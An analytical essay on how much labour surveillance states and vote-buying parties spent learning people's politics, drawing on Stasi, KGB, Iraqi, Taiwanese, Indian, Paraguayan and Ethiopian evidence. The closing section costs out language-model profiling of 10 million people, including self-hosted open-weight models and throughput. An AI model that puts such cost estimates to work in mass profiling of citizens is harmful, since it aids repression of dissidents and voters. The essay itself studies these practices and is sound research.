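According to a Stasi dictionary, MfS (1985), officers carried out a security check before a person's appointment to a sensitive job and could repeat or extend it afterwards. The dictionary also has an entry for people the Stasi needed to know about because an enemy might use them. Their nationality, occupation, social position or contacts could be enough to put them in this category, whatever they thought of the government.

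One appointment could also lead to checks on several people. Most of the requests for information in MfS (1989), an internal report on the Stasi's investigative work, concerned security checks, especially on relatives and acquaintances of people who travelled abroad for work or served in the armed services. More than forty years after the war, clerks searching old papers for these checks found 22 former members of the Gestapo or the SS security service, 68 Nazi-era policemen and 14 former concentration camp guards.

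Officers needed the card indexes to find anyone in the archive. The NZ Herald reports totals of 39 million cards and 111 kilometres of files. That is more than two cards per resident, but it doesn't mean the Stasi had a dossier on everyone. One central index covered people, another covered hostile organisations, and some people would have had several cards. The cards mainly served the tying step, because officers used them to check whether a name in a new report already appeared elsewhere. An ordinary database could have replaced them without any AI.

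If something looked suspicious, the Stasi often began with an "operational person check". Mielke explained that this could lead to a preliminary file, the recruitment of an informant or some other measure. The most serious stage was the "operational case", which the Stasi usually opened after a tip that someone had broken East German law, including its laws against political dissent. Officers then investigated the suspect and looked into their family, friends and colleagues. They drew up plans of action and continued until they could propose a consequence or drop the case.

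When leaflets, slogans or anonymous letters appeared, Stasi officers opened a case against an unknown person and checked everyone they thought might be the author, according to Stasi-Mediathek. A language model might have helped them compare texts, but not find out who had been near the wall when a slogan went up.

A case could end with criminal charges, an attempt to recruit the suspect, or *Zersetzung* (roughly "decomposition"), a covert campaign to break up a group or destroy a person's confidence. Officers spread rumours that mixed true and false claims, or arranged for someone to keep failing at work. The Stasi increasingly preferred *Zersetzung* to arrests in the 1970s and 1980s because political trials damaged East Germany's reputation abroad.

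Campaigns against a target were slow work. Officers had to prepare detailed plans and get approval from a senior officer, or from the minister or his deputy if the target was prominent. A campaign often combined several measures over a long period, and some measures needed help from employers or other state bodies. All this work went into deciding what to do and carrying it out, and it began only after the officers had made up their minds about the person.

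The Stasi's 1976 guideline told senior officers to compare the time spent on cases with the benefit to society when they wrote their yearly reviews. Researchers today can't neatly divide that time into collecting information and judging it. An officer who met an informant chose the questions, decided which answers to believe and wrote the report, and the archive can't show how much time went on each task.

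Informants also judged people before any officer did, by choosing what to mention. An informant who reported that a colleague had "a negative attitude" had already reduced several months of conversation to a judgment. A machine processing the report would have started from that judgment rather than from the conversations.

### Vetting people in Soviet Lithuania

Lithuania was part of the Soviet Union until 1990, and the KGB, the Soviet secret police, left about a million pages that researchers can now read on microfilm in California. The Hoover Institution, which holds the collection, says it has gaps because the KGB destroyed many thousands of files or took them to Russia as Soviet rule collapsed. The collection still shows ordinary vetting in unusual detail.

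Anyone who wanted a responsible job in Soviet industry needed a KGB clearance to see secret papers, since even routine plans were secret. Lezina (2020) says in *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* that the clearance system was based on loyalty and helped keep out people the authorities considered politically undesirable. The system affected the working lives of millions.

*Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy* (Harrison and Zaksauskienė, 2013) gives the fullest account of the procedure. In 1973 the KGB's economic department in Lithuania issued 4,257 clearances and refused about 7% of applicants, or roughly 320 people. The department had 26 officers in 1966. If it was still about that size, each officer handled around 175 decisions that year, or less than one per working day. The same officers also inspected offices that held secret papers, ran informants and lectured workers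 on vigilance.

The system still struggled to keep up as the number of jobs that needed clearance grew. Some applications took so long that managers let candidates see secret papers while they waited. In 1963 the authorities cut the number of posts in Lithuanian industry and science that needed clearance by 30%. This is good evidence that labour was a limit, because officials gave up vetting some people to reduce the work. They might have kept those posts on the list if each check had taken less work.

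The officers often looked for very simple things. In December 1972 the KGB in Panevėžys, a town of 73,000 people, sent the capital a list of 176 residents who had something compromising in their files. The list covers people who held fairly senior jobs or had asked to travel abroad, so it isn't a random sample. Harrison and Zaksauskienė sorted the 321 pieces of evidence against these residents by whether they concerned the past or the present, and whether the person had any choice in the matter.

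| Evidence held against the 176 people | Past | Present |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances outside their control | 167 | 65 |
| Things they had done | 55 | 34 |

Just over half the evidence concerned facts such as being born into a wealthy family before the war or having a father who resisted the Soviet occupation. Present circumstances included having a brother in West Germany, which was both the reason to apply for a visa and the reason to be refused one. Only 34 items, about a tenth, described something the person had recently done, such as going to church, criticising the government or meeting foreigners without permission.

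A clerk could apply most of these tests by looking up names in old registers. The teacher's petition would have needed some thought, but her brother-in-law's party membership would have counted against her as soon as somebody found it. A language model could have searched the records faster and coped with messy handwriting or several languages, but it would have had little to interpret. It might have helped with recent remarks, but people rarely made those in writing, and the police heard about them from colleagues who were informants.

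The crude tests had some use, at least from the KGB's point of view. A survey of Soviet refugees found that the best predictor of deep hostility to the system was having been arrested, or having a relative who had been. But the 34 Panevėžys residents with recent offences were less likely than the others to have a suspicious family history, and more likely to belong to the party or its youth league. Harrison and Zaksauskienė warn against reading much into these differences, because of how people got onto the list, but they do suggest that some people with bad family histories had learned to keep quiet, while some party members felt free to say what they liked.

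Enforcing a decision was also harder than making it. Of the 176 people, 79 held senior jobs despite the evidence against them. Ten had been refused clearance but still held posts that required it. When the KGB rejected a candidate, the manager had to blame poor work or conduct, because nobody was allowed to mention the KGB. Managers often preferred to ignore the rejection. The director of the Elfa electrical factory in Vilnius thought missing his production target was worse than annoying the KGB, so he put off removing unreliable employees whenever his KGB supervisor changed. In one case he kept this up for almost twenty years.

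### Officers with little to read

The Lithuanian KGB archives don't show the overload of reports you would expect if reading was the bottleneck. The KGB there had fewer than 1,200 employees for 3.1 million people. Between 1967 and 1971, it recorded an average of 2,531 useful alerts and 1,183 open cases a year, or about two alerts and one case per employee. It prosecuted about 35 people a year. Only about one informer in four produced a useful alert in a given year.

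The figures cover only alerts that proved worth following up, so they leave out the worthless reports that somebody also had to read. They also don't show how much time officers spent on each case. Harrison and Zaksauskienė still conclude that the officers did not have heavy caseloads.

Adding informers did not produce more cases. The number of staff hardly changed in the 1960s, but Harrison and Zaksauskienė's figures imply that the informer network grew from an average of roughly 6,600 in the first half of the decade to roughly 10,000 in the years around 1970. Open cases fell by about a quarter over the same period. The more likely explanation is that there was less to find, since the armed resistance had ended in 1953 and the people who remembered independence were getting old. It is less likely that officers could not process what the extra informers told them, because each officer had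 so few alerts.

The KGB also stayed small for reasons other than money. Soviet rulers had learned to keep the secret police on a tight budget because a large service could threaten them personally. Software that reads text would ease that problem somewhat, since it adds capacity without adding officers who might one day turn against the leader.

Where the KGB was short of people, it concentrated its informers in colleges, research institutes and sensitive workplaces, where educated young people gathered, and probably left many small places unobserved. In 1966 it knew of 8,179 former nationalists and wartime collaborators who had come back from prison or exile, and it was watching 784 of them. It presumably had some idea of the politics of the other nine-tenths, but either did not think them worth watching or could not spare the people.

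Harrison and Zaksauskienė cite an estimate that the KGB in Lithuania spent a third of its staff time complying with rules to protect its own secrets. Harrison (2011), in *Accounting for Secrets*, compares the procedures to a tax on every piece of government business. The rules were themselves secret, so records of how secret papers were handled had to be protected in the same way. Better software could have kept these records, but a service that feared leaks might also have imposed secrecy rules on the software.

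Officers also had to investigate events that might have been sabotage, such as a hayrick fire, a train derailment or a broken machine. The cause was usually an accident or carelessness. When workers at a parts factory in Ukmergė went on strike over a pay cut in 1969, a KGB captain went there, listened to both sides and told the managers to communicate better. The staff totals include this work as well as profiling, but a machine that reads files could have done little of it.

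Loyalty vetting also harmed the rest of the economy. Managers could avoid delays by choosing someone with a clean record over someone who was good at the job. A capable engineer with an awkward family history had a reason to avoid promotion, because it would lead the KGB to check the file. Nobody has measured these losses. Harrison's *Secret Leviathan* describes a wider tradeoff, in which the Soviet state accepted that secrecy made it less capable because secrecy also helped it survive. Cheap profiling would not remove these losses and could increase them if officials used it to vet people for many more jobs.

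### Where Iraq's files ran out

The Ba'th Party ruled Iraq until the American invasion of 2003. The historian Joseph Sassoon told Stanford News (2018) that he was surprised by how carefully the party had filed and cross-referenced information on people from high school to retirement, over more than thirty years. The party examined applicants to military colleges and police academies particularly closely, collecting information on every aspect of their lives.

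A lifelong file saves work later, because an officer vetting a boy at 18 can use what his school has already noted about his family and politics. But somebody had to keep writing those notes every year for millions of people who might never apply for anything. The system also relied on informants as well as good filing, and Sassoon was struck by how many there were.

The files covered some people better than others. *State of Repression*, by the political scientist Lisa Blaydes, uses records captured from the party's headquarters to study whom the regime punished and why some Iraqis worked with it. According to عجفت الغور's reading notes on the book, Blaydes found that the regime could never see everyone's politics clearly from the centre. It could punish individuals where it knew people well, but tended to punish whole groups where it knew them badly.

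Collective punishment hurt the regime because it strengthened the divisions between groups that the regime claimed to have overcome. People who had kept out of politics learned that doing so would not protect them. Better information might therefore have made repression narrower and safer for the ruler, as the theory of dictatorship mentioned at the start of this account predicts.

It is less clear that having more people to read the files would have supplied the information. A regime with few informants in a district gets few reports from it, and a language model can't summarise reports that nobody wrote. Phones and social media could fill some of that gap today, but mostly where people use them to talk about politics. Blaydes and Helfont also note in *Ba‘thist Iraq Through Archives* that the files left Iraq after the invasion and that local scholars face barriers to using them, so the people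 best placed to correct a misreading of them often can't.

### China's watchers

Minxin Pei's estimates for China are based on local yearbooks and are much less certain than a count from captured files. He estimates that China has millions of informants, which is at least one or two per thousand people in a population of about 1.4 billion, not counting police. He also estimates that 7.3 to 12.7 million people are in the two surveillance programmes, or about five to nine per thousand.

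These figures suggest that assigning watchers is the most expensive part of the work. If local governments gave everyone in the two programmes five watchers, as some targets get around sensitive dates, they would need more than 36 million watchers, even on the lower estimate. The authorities must therefore watch only a small fraction of the people on their lists this closely, and only for short periods. Most of the others presumably get an occasional visit or phone call.

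The informants' work is harder to divide up, because someone who reports on classmates or neighbours collects information and judges what matters at the same time, as informants did in East Germany. The yearbooks also don't show how many hours the police spend reading informants' reports.

### How much of the work was reading

No archive records the share of labour that went on reading and judging, but a rough estimate is possible for Lithuania. It assumes that an officer spent one day on the paperwork for each alert, ten days on each open case and one day on each clearance decision. It also assumes that all 10,000 informers handed in one report a month, and that each report took an hour to read. On those assumptions, reading and judging would have taken about 34,000 working days a year, roughly an eighth of the 276,000 or so days worked by a staff of just under 1,200.

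The assumptions are guesses, and the figures come from slightly different years. The sum also leaves out staff who read intercepted letters or listened to telephone calls, some of which a machine could have done. But even if the true total were twice as large, about three-quarters of the staff's time would have gone to other work.

If the Stasi officers who ran informants spent half their time on paperwork, and the staff who handled post, telephones and files did an equal amount of reading, the total would be the work of about 12,500 people, or 14% of the full-time staff. Both estimates exclude the informants' own time, which was mostly unpaid and which a reading machine would not have replaced.

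| Service | Staff and informants per thousand people | People on file or under watch | Share of staff work a text-reading machine could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stasi, 1989 | About 17 (estimate), including about 6 staff | 39 million index cards, some of them for organisations or for the same person | 10–20% (rough estimate) |
| KGB in Lithuania, around 1970 | 3.8 (estimate), including about 0.4 staff | 784 former nationalists and collaborators and 132 former foreign agents under watch in 1966 | 10–20% (rough estimate) |
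| Chinese state, recent years | At least 1 or 2 (rough estimate, informants only) | 7.3–12.7 million people (Pei's estimate) | No basis for an estimate |

The number of watchers varied widely, even between similar governments. Harrison and Zaksauskienė put Poland at 1 per thousand in 1970 and 2.8 in 1985, and the Soviet Union at 3.1 in 1935. They say nobody has yet explained the differences. Poland in 1970 had about a seventeenth of East Germany's density of watchers, yet its communist government lasted just as long. It therefore seems unlikely that dictatorships needed a fixed amount of watching.

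The last column of the table shows how much of the old work a machine could have taken over, but it leaves out the work these services never did because reading took so much labor. In 1966 about 430,000 Lithuanians were exchanging letters with relatives abroad, which the KGB regarded as a risk. If each of them received one letter a month and each letter took five minutes to read, checking them all would have required about 230 full-time readers, equal to a fifth of the Lithuanian KGB. A language model could have read every letter, but someone would still have had to open and reseal the envelopes, a step that email doesn't require.

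## How party machines learned who their supporters were

Parties that trade benefits for votes rarely leave archives like those of the Stasi or the KGB, because vote buying is usually illegal and brokers keep much of what they know in their heads. In one of the best exceptions, a researcher in Taiwan worked inside a campaign of the Kuomintang, the party that had ruled the island since the 1940s, and obtained its internal records.

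### Buying a township in Taiwan

In *Dilemmas of Electoral Clientelism*, Wang and Kurzman (2007) describe the Kuomintang's 1993 campaign to win back the county executive's post in a largely rural county of nearly a million people. Wang spent two months with the campaign, partly in a branch office in what they call Township 20. The opposition incumbent was popular, so the Kuomintang put more money and people into this race than into any other race for county executive.

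The township's campaign committee chose 26 directors, nearly all of whom were relatives, classmates, colleagues or fellow villagers of its leaders. The directors picked 99 assistants, and together they recruited 522 brokers. At first each broker listed the voters whose votes he meant to buy. This worked badly, because some brokers listed people they had no influence over and the same names appeared on several lists. The committee found it better to put all the brokers from a district in one room and divide the voters by address. One broker was responsible for ten households besides his own, those of relatives, friends and a neighbour, and some of them helped him pay the others.

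Brokers reported how people had responded, and the committee used their reports and past results to work out how many votes it was buying in each precinct. If the share was too low, it told the brokers to buy more. By the end it had bought the votes of 14,090 of the 21,161 eligible voters, or 67%. The Kuomintang presumably bought so many because it expected some people to take the money and vote for somebody else. Most of those paid got NT$300 (about $10), enough for two cheap restaurant meals. The money usually arrived the night before the election, which left rivals no time to outbid the party.

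The Kuomintang candidate won the county with 51.3% of the vote. In Township 20 he got 7,691 votes, 45.4% fewer than the party had bought. The gap ranged from 21% to 63% across precincts. Wang and Kurzman treat 45.4% as the minimum share of paid voters who defected, because some people must have voted for the Kuomintang without being paid.

That conclusion depends on the money having reached the voters. The records give totals rather than individual votes, and a broker who pocketed the cash would still have reported the votes as bought. A leading campaign official told the researchers that embezzlement didn't explain the whole gap, but nobody knows how much of it embezzlement did explain. Other Taiwanese estimates are similar or worse. In the Taipei Times (2001), Li Hsi-kun, a political scientist and former candidate, put the success rate of vote buying at about 30% in Taipei County and up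 to 50% elsewhere.

### What the knowledge cost

Buying votes in Township 20 at NT$300 each cost about NT$4.2 million, or NT$550 (roughly $18) for each of the 7,691 votes the candidate actually received. Wang and Kurzman estimate that salaries, brokers' commissions, advertising and other expenses came to at least as much again across the county. Each extra vote the money won cost more than that, because some of the 7,691 voters would have supported the Kuomintang anyway.

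The price of a vote has varied widely elsewhere. Political Science Now's *Can Politicians Buy Votes?* reports the political scientist Daniel Gingerich's calculation that a Brazilian legislator spent about $28 per vote in 1962, in 2020 dollars. Candidates in the British election of 1868 spent about $570 per vote on the same basis. The $18 in Taiwan is about $33 in 2020 dollars and covers only payments to voters.

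The campaign also needed 647 agents, counting the directors and assistants, or about 31 for every thousand voters. Including children in the population would lower that to perhaps 20 per thousand residents, still slightly more than the Stasi's 17. But the Kuomintang needed its agents for only a few weeks, and most only had to keep track of people they already knew.

The party struggled to find enough good brokers. In one election, all eight candidates had asked the same well-connected organiser for help. Campaigns short of brokers hired people who didn't visit their voters, didn't report back or even supported the other side. The party chose brokers more for their prestige and energy than for their loyalty, so it couldn't necessarily trust the people who were best at finding out about voters.

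Some of the waste came from poor record-keeping. In another township, the Kuomintang paid one local faction to buy 14,000 votes and its rival to buy 6,000, although there were only about 18,000 voters. The factions seldom compared lists, and if they bought what they were paid to buy, at least 2,000 people must have been on both. Comparing the lists in a spreadsheet could have revealed the duplicates if either faction had been willing to hand over its list. A better voter file would not have helped in a third township, where the campaign fully expected a faction to steal the money it was sent, but paid anyway to stop the faction from joining the opposition.

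### Punishing people for how they vote

Taiwanese brokers relied mainly on friendship and obligation, and little on coercion. *Perverse Accountability* (2005), by the political scientist Susan Stokes, describes a harsher method, in which the party punishes voters who don't keep their side of the bargain. This reverses how elections are supposed to work, with voters punishing politicians who let them down.

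Stokes argues that parties get around the secret ballot by working their way into voters' social networks and inferring how individuals voted. She models the relationship between party and voter as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both can do better by cooperating over time. A voter who expects to need the party's help again has a reason not to cheat.

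A simplified version shows how much the party has to know. Suppose voting for a party she dislikes costs a voter *c*, and the future benefits she could lose are worth *V*. If she defects, the party realises it with probability *p*. If she stays loyal, it wrongly concludes that she defected with probability *q*. Defecting costs her *pV* on average, while loyalty costs her *c* + *qV*, so the threat works only if

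(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *c*.

If the future benefits are worth $100 to her and she would pay $5 to vote freely, the party needs a gap of only five percentage points between its rates of correct and false accusations. Poor information can therefore be enough when people depend heavily on the party. If the party pays her $10 once and offers nothing later, *V* is zero, and even perfect information would be useless because the party has nothing left to take away.

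Stokes tested her argument on data from Argentina, where scholars have often studied the Peronist party's brokers. According to Golden, Simeon Nichter reanalysed the same data in 2008 and concluded that the handouts were meant to get loyal supporters to the polls rather than to change votes. Checking whether people voted takes much less surveillance than checking how they voted, but the party still has to know who its loyal supporters are.

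Brokers may also be able to monitor groups of voters through published vote counts, especially in small precincts. Township 20 was poorly suited to this because its precincts averaged about 1,200 voters and 36 agents. The party had results for each precinct, but a bad result didn't show which agent's voters had defected, let alone which individual voters had.

### The guessing test in Rajasthan

All of this assumes that brokers know people's politics. In *Does Clientelism Work?* (2014), Mark Schneider tested this assumption in Rajasthan, a poor and mostly rural Indian state where two parties, Congress and the BJP, win most of the vote. He surveyed about a thousand voters in 96 village councils in 2013, about nine months before a state election. Voters marked their choice on a mock secret ballot. The next day, each village-council president was shown the photographs, names and house numbers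 of ten of these voters and guessed which party each would support.

Council presidents are a reasonable stand-in for brokers because they help decide who gets anti-poverty benefits, and 92% said they had campaigned for a state politician in the past five years. They said they knew 95% of the voters they were shown, but they guessed wrong 35.5% of the time.

They were right 64.5% of the time, which is better than a coin toss and better than assuming that everybody supported the BJP, which would have been right 56% of the time. But Schneider found that a rule requiring no local knowledge would have been right 65.3% of the time. The rule used polls published in newspapers, which showed how each caste and religious group had voted in the previous two state elections. If a group leaned clearly towards one party, all its members were assigned to that party. Otherwise, they were assigned by coin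 toss. Schneider concludes that a politician who wanted to know voters' preferences would do better to hire a polling agency than to employ brokers.

The presidents were right about 79% of people who felt close to the president's party, compared with 57% of those who felt close to another party and 55% of those who felt close to none. Schneider takes this to mean that local leaders know their own side well, and makes the same point in the abstract of the published version, *Do local leaders know their voters?* (2019).

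But the presidents may simply have been optimistic. They correctly identified their own supporters 15.7 percentage points more often than the polling rule did, but opposition supporters 15.3 points less often. They counted roughly 79% of their own supporters and 43% of opposition supporters as their own, a gap of 36 points. The rule would have counted about 63% and 28%, a gap of 35 or 36 points. On these figures, the presidents were no better than the rule at telling the two groups apart and were just more likely to assume that any voter supported them.

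If a party used guesses like these to withhold benefits, it would punish about 57% of opponents and 21% of its own supporters. Under the inequality above, the threat would work on voters who valued their future benefits nearly three times as much as voting the way they wanted. That might be true of a family that relied on the party for food. The party might also lose some of the supporters it punished.

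More experience or better access didn't seem to help. Presidents with more schooling, more terms in office or politicians in the family guessed no better than others. Ward members, who each represent about 100 households compared with a president's 1,100, were right 66.4% of the time. The presidents were also no better at guessing the politics of people who had attended rallies, canvassed or put party flags outside their homes. Either the presidents hadn't noticed these activities, or people went to rallies for parties they didn't intend to vote for, as the teacher did when her school provided a bus.

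The test has weaknesses. Nobody had paid the presidents to find out about these particular voters, and some voters may not have made up their minds nine months before an election. The mock ballot also depends on voters being honest with an interviewer. Even so, guessing should have been easy in Rajasthan, where communities are small and castes lean towards particular parties, which is why Schneider chose it.

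### Paraguay's brokers and the people who return favours

Brokers in rural Paraguay did better. Finan and Schechter (2011), in *Vote-Buying and Reciprocity*, interviewed 38 of the 43 brokers working in ten villages and asked each broker questions about 30 randomly chosen villagers. The brokers knew 87% of them. They correctly said whether someone supported the Colorado party 77% of the time, and the Liberal party 83%. They also correctly said whether someone had voted in the 2006 municipal elections 71% of the time. A person guessing from only the sample's average turnout would have been right 56% of the time.

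Schneider suggests that guessing was easier in Paraguay because one party had dominated for decades and people had little faith in the country's elections. The brokers were also far more experienced than Rajasthan's council presidents, who rarely served more than one term. On average, they had lived in their villages for 39 years and been brokers for 18. Party registration in Paraguay is also public, so anyone could look up a registered villager and make a good guess without local knowledge. Finan and Schechter compared the brokers' answers with random guesses rather than with guesses based on the register.

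A party hardly needs brokers to identify its supporters where a register or signed petition already shows people's politics, as Venezuela's list of people who signed against its president did. It may still need brokers to learn who will return a favour, which is more useful to know. A voter who feels obliged to repay a gift can be worth paying even if nobody will ever check her ballot.

Finan and Schechter measured this tendency with a game they had run in 2002. One player received 8,000 guaraníes, about $1.60, and could send some of it to a second player. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the second player decided how much to return. Someone who returns a large share however they are treated may just be generous, so the researchers took the share each person returned after generous treatment and subtracted the share they returned after stingy treatment. The difference measures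 how much a person's kindness depends on how kindly others treat them.

The researchers could match game scores to answers about the 2006 election for 140 people. A person who scored one standard deviation higher was 9.6 percentage points more likely to say that a party had offered them something for their vote, an increase of more than 40% over the average rate. The result held when the researchers allowed for wealth, education, party support, altruism and the size of people's social networks, and also when they used the brokers' accounts of who had received offers instead of the villagers'.

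About 26% of people surveyed said they had received an offer, worth $48 on average, at a time when a day's farm work paid $3 or $4. Fear of being found out doesn't seem to explain why recipients kept their word. In a later survey of 119 households, 81% said votes were secret, and the earlier data showed no sign that brokers had favoured people who doubted it. But the sample of 140 people was small, and brokers' predictions of how much villagers would give away in another game correlated only weakly with the real amounts (0.084).

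### How gossip reaches a broker

If brokers can spot people who return favours, somebody has to tell them who those people are. In *Brokering Votes with Information Spread via Social Networks*, Duarte, Finan and colleagues (2025) returned to the data from these villages to find out how brokers learn this, so their evidence extends the earlier study but isn't an independent check on it. They used reports from 32 brokers about 295 villagers, 932 broker-villager pairs in all, along with a map of who in each village was related to whom, lent money to whom or helped whom when they were ill.

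From the map they calculated a measure called "hearing", the number of times a broker could expect to hear a given piece of news about a given person. In each round, anyone who has just heard the news passes it to each of their contacts with probability *p*, and the process runs for seven rounds. If *g* is the table of who is connected to whom, hearing is the broker's entry in

*pg* + (*pg*)² + … + (*pg*)⁷.

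In the villages studied, *p*, the probability that news passes from one person to a friend in a given round, was between 0.08 and 0.14. If *p* is 0.1, a broker hears a friend's news directly 0.1 times on average. If the broker and the villager aren't connected but have three friends in common, the news can travel by three two-step routes, each with a probability of 0.01, so the broker hears it 0.03 times on average in the second round. Longer routes add a little more.

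Brokers knew more about people with higher hearing scores and were more likely to approach them or offer them something. A hearing score one standard deviation higher was associated with a vote-buying measure about 0.32 standard deviations higher. The comparison accounts for differences between brokers and between villagers, so it doesn't simply reflect sociable brokers talking to popular people.

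Brokers approached or made offers to 75% of people registered with their own party, regardless of how likely those people were to return a favour. They reached only 38% of everybody else, and chose people who returned favours when they could learn through the village network who did. Parties seem to have recruited brokers with this in mind. Brokers were about 40 percentiles more central than other villagers in the network of people outside their own party, but no more central among its members. Duarte and colleagues studied existing friendships rather than randomly assigned ones, and their maps leave out some connections, so part of the pattern may have other causes.

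One Colorado broker said that brokers learned about people entirely through *ñe'embegue*, the Guaraní word for gossip. This gossip was cheap. According to focus groups, brokers earned $50 to $100 a month for two to four months around an election. With about four brokers per village, the two main parties together would have paid between $400 and $1,700 per village in wages, much of it for visiting people and handing things out. A party that replaced the gossip with software would save only part of a small expense, and whether software could do the rest of a broker's job is a separate question.

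### One watcher for every few households

Parties in power can go further and assign someone to watch every household. Ethiopia's ruling coalition, the EPRDF, developed a system known as "one-to-five", in which one person led five others. In the countryside, a "model" farmer was usually responsible for five neighbouring households. Officially, the groups spread advice on farming and health, but they also gave the party a contact who would notice if someone stopped coming to meetings.

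Human Rights Watch (2010), in *Development without Freedom*, linked the party's village-level control to access to aid. Villagers told its researchers that local officials had denied opposition supporters seed, fertiliser, loans and food aid. The government rejected the findings, and foreign donors disputed that the abuse was systematic. If the villagers were right, this is close to the bargain Stokes describes, with a very large *V*. A farmer who can't get fertiliser may lose much of the year's harvest, so even a small risk of being reported would be frightening.

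As designed, one-to-five needed one leader for every six households, including the leader's own. Ethiopia had roughly 85 million people in 2010. Assuming five people per household, full coverage would have taken about 2.8 million leaders. They were mostly unpaid, but if each had spent two hours a week on the role, their combined hours would have equaled those of about 140,000 full-time staff.

Starting in August 2019, the government of Andhra Pradesh, a southern Indian state of about 50 million people, appointed about 260,000 village and ward volunteers. Each looked after about 50 households, delivering pensions and helping people apply for benefits, for 5,000 rupees (about $60) a month. The volunteers may also have watched these households for the government. Their pay came to 100 rupees per household per month, or about $14 a year, and about $190 million a year in total.

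Opposition politicians accused the volunteers of collecting personal data and profiling voters for the governing YSR Congress Party, which denied it. The volunteers had the opportunity, since they visited the same families every month and knew which benefits each one received. Before the 2024 election, India's Election Commission barred them from handing out benefits.

| System | Households per person | People per 1,000 households |
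|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, one-to-five leaders (on paper) | 6 | 167 |
| Taiwan, brokers in one precinct of Township 20 | 7 | 148 |
| Andhra Pradesh, volunteers | 50 | 20 |
| Rajasthan, ward members | 100 | 10 |
| Rajasthan, village-council presidents | 1,100 | 1 |

China's grid attendants, who each cover about 300 families, would come near the bottom of the table. Nobody has tested how well the Ethiopian leaders or the Andhra volunteers could guess their neighbours' politics. In Rajasthan, having a tenth as many households to know made almost no difference to accuracy, so a watcher with six households may not know much more about how they vote than one with fifty.

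The denser systems could make it hard for people to forget that they depended on the party, but even that had limits. The EPRDF and its allies won every seat in Ethiopia's parliament in 2015, but mass protests began within months and forced the prime minister to resign in 2018. After nearly five years of monthly visits to almost every household in Andhra Pradesh, the YSR Congress Party won only 11 of the 175 state assembly seats in the 2024 election.

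## What a profile costs when a language model writes it

Reading and judging probably took up a fifth or less of staff time at the Stasi and the Lithuanian KGB. Language models have cut the cost of that work more than any other. AI companies publish their prices, so anyone can estimate the cost of having a model read what a whole country has written. That estimate covers only one of the five steps from information to consequence, so the other four must be priced too.

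### What a million tokens costs

*Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, lists prices of $8 for every million tokens the model reads and $40 for every million it writes. OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, but only $0.10 and $0.50 for its small model, GPT-6 Luna. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, so Luna can read seven or eight novels for ten cents.

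Governments can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's permission or knowledge. The Chinese company DeepSeek makes such models and also sells access to them. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists V4 Pro at $0.66 and $1.98 per million tokens outside peak hours and twice that at peak. That is several times Luna's price, but a security service can run the model on its own computers without sharing its records with a foreign company.

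The input price of OpenAI's cheapest current model fell about tenfold between late July and late September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that on 30 July OpenAI, under pressure from cheaper Chinese models, cut the input price of GPT-6 Luna's predecessor by roughly 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens. Luna replaced it on 22 September at half that price, according to the vendor Yotta Labs (2026). OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* mentions large-scale document analysis as work that "can become economical to run broadly". OpenAI was presumably thinking of businesses, but lower prices also make it cheaper to analyse police files.

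The best models haven't become cheaper in the same way. Yotta Labs notes that Astra went on sale in September at double the price of OpenAI's previous flagship. For profiling, though, the price of a fixed level of ability matters more, because summarising someone's posts doesn't get harder each year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that this price falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year.

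Epoch AI earlier estimated that prices were falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. GPT-4 cost about $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by February 2025 a model that scored slightly higher on a broad exam-style test cost $0.18. Epoch AI now warns that such comparisons may overstate the ability of small models, which do disproportionately well on tests and seem more brittle elsewhere. A cheap model that does well on tests might still miss the sarcasm in the teacher's post about a romantic evening by candlelight.

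A government that runs its own models buys chips instead of tokens. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen much faster, so most of that fall must come from better models and software. A government gets some of those gains whenever it downloads a newer model.

### Reading ten million files

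Suppose a government wants to profile 10 million adults and has 50,000 tokens of text (roughly 37,500 English words) about each. Someone who posted 20 words a day would take about five years to write that much. At $0.50 per million tokens, processing the text for all 10 million people with a model would cost $250,000.

If people read the files instead and spent two hours on each, they would need 20 million hours, or about 11,000 staff-years of 1,800 hours. Two hours is optimistic, because they would have to read more than 300 words a minute and take no notes. Finishing in a year would take about 11,000 readers, or only one for every 900 people, while the Stasi had about one full-time employee for every 176 East Germans. A determined enough government could therefore have paid people to read all the files at least once.

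Suppose the model flags 1% of people and officers spend two hours checking each one. The checking takes 200,000 hours, or about 111 staff-years, and costs more than the machine reading at any wage above $1.25 an hour.

The table repeats the calculation with real prices and an assumed cost of $10 an hour for an officer. It also adds 2,000 output tokens per person, enough for a short summary and some of the hidden reasoning that companies bill for.

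| Reader | Cost for 10 million files | Cost per file | Share flagged at which checking costs as much as reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $60,000 | $0.006 | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | $370,000 | $0.037 | 0.18% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4.8 million | $0.48 | 2.4% |
| People | $200 million | $20 | n/a |

Human readers would cost about 3,300 times as much as Luna, but only about 40 times as much as Fable. Using either model would cost twice as much in a language that needs twice as many tokens as English. OpenAI charges 40% less for requests that can wait up to eight hours.

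DeepSeek lets a customer run 500 requests to V4 Pro at once, so if each file took half a minute, the whole job would take about a week, or slightly longer if the customer avoided peak hours.

The last column comes from a simple formula. If *m* is the cost of machine reading per person, *f* the share of people the model flags, *h* the hours an officer spends on each flagged person and *w* the hourly wage, the cost per person is

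*m* + *f* × *h* × *w*.

With Luna, *m* is $0.006 and checking costs $0.20, so checking makes up 97% of the total bill of $2.06 million. Paying ten times as much per token would add only $540,000. Flagging 10% of people instead of 1% would add $18 million, and so would spending 20 hours on each flagged person instead of two. The total therefore depends mostly on how many people the model flags and how long officers spend checking each one. Tokens cost more than checking only with a model as expensive as Fable, and then only if it flags fewer than about 2.4% of people.

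Further price cuts would make little difference to this job. At GPT-4's price in March 2023, the reading alone would have cost nearly $20 million. Prices have since fallen enough to change what a government can afford, but another tenfold fall would save it only $54,000.

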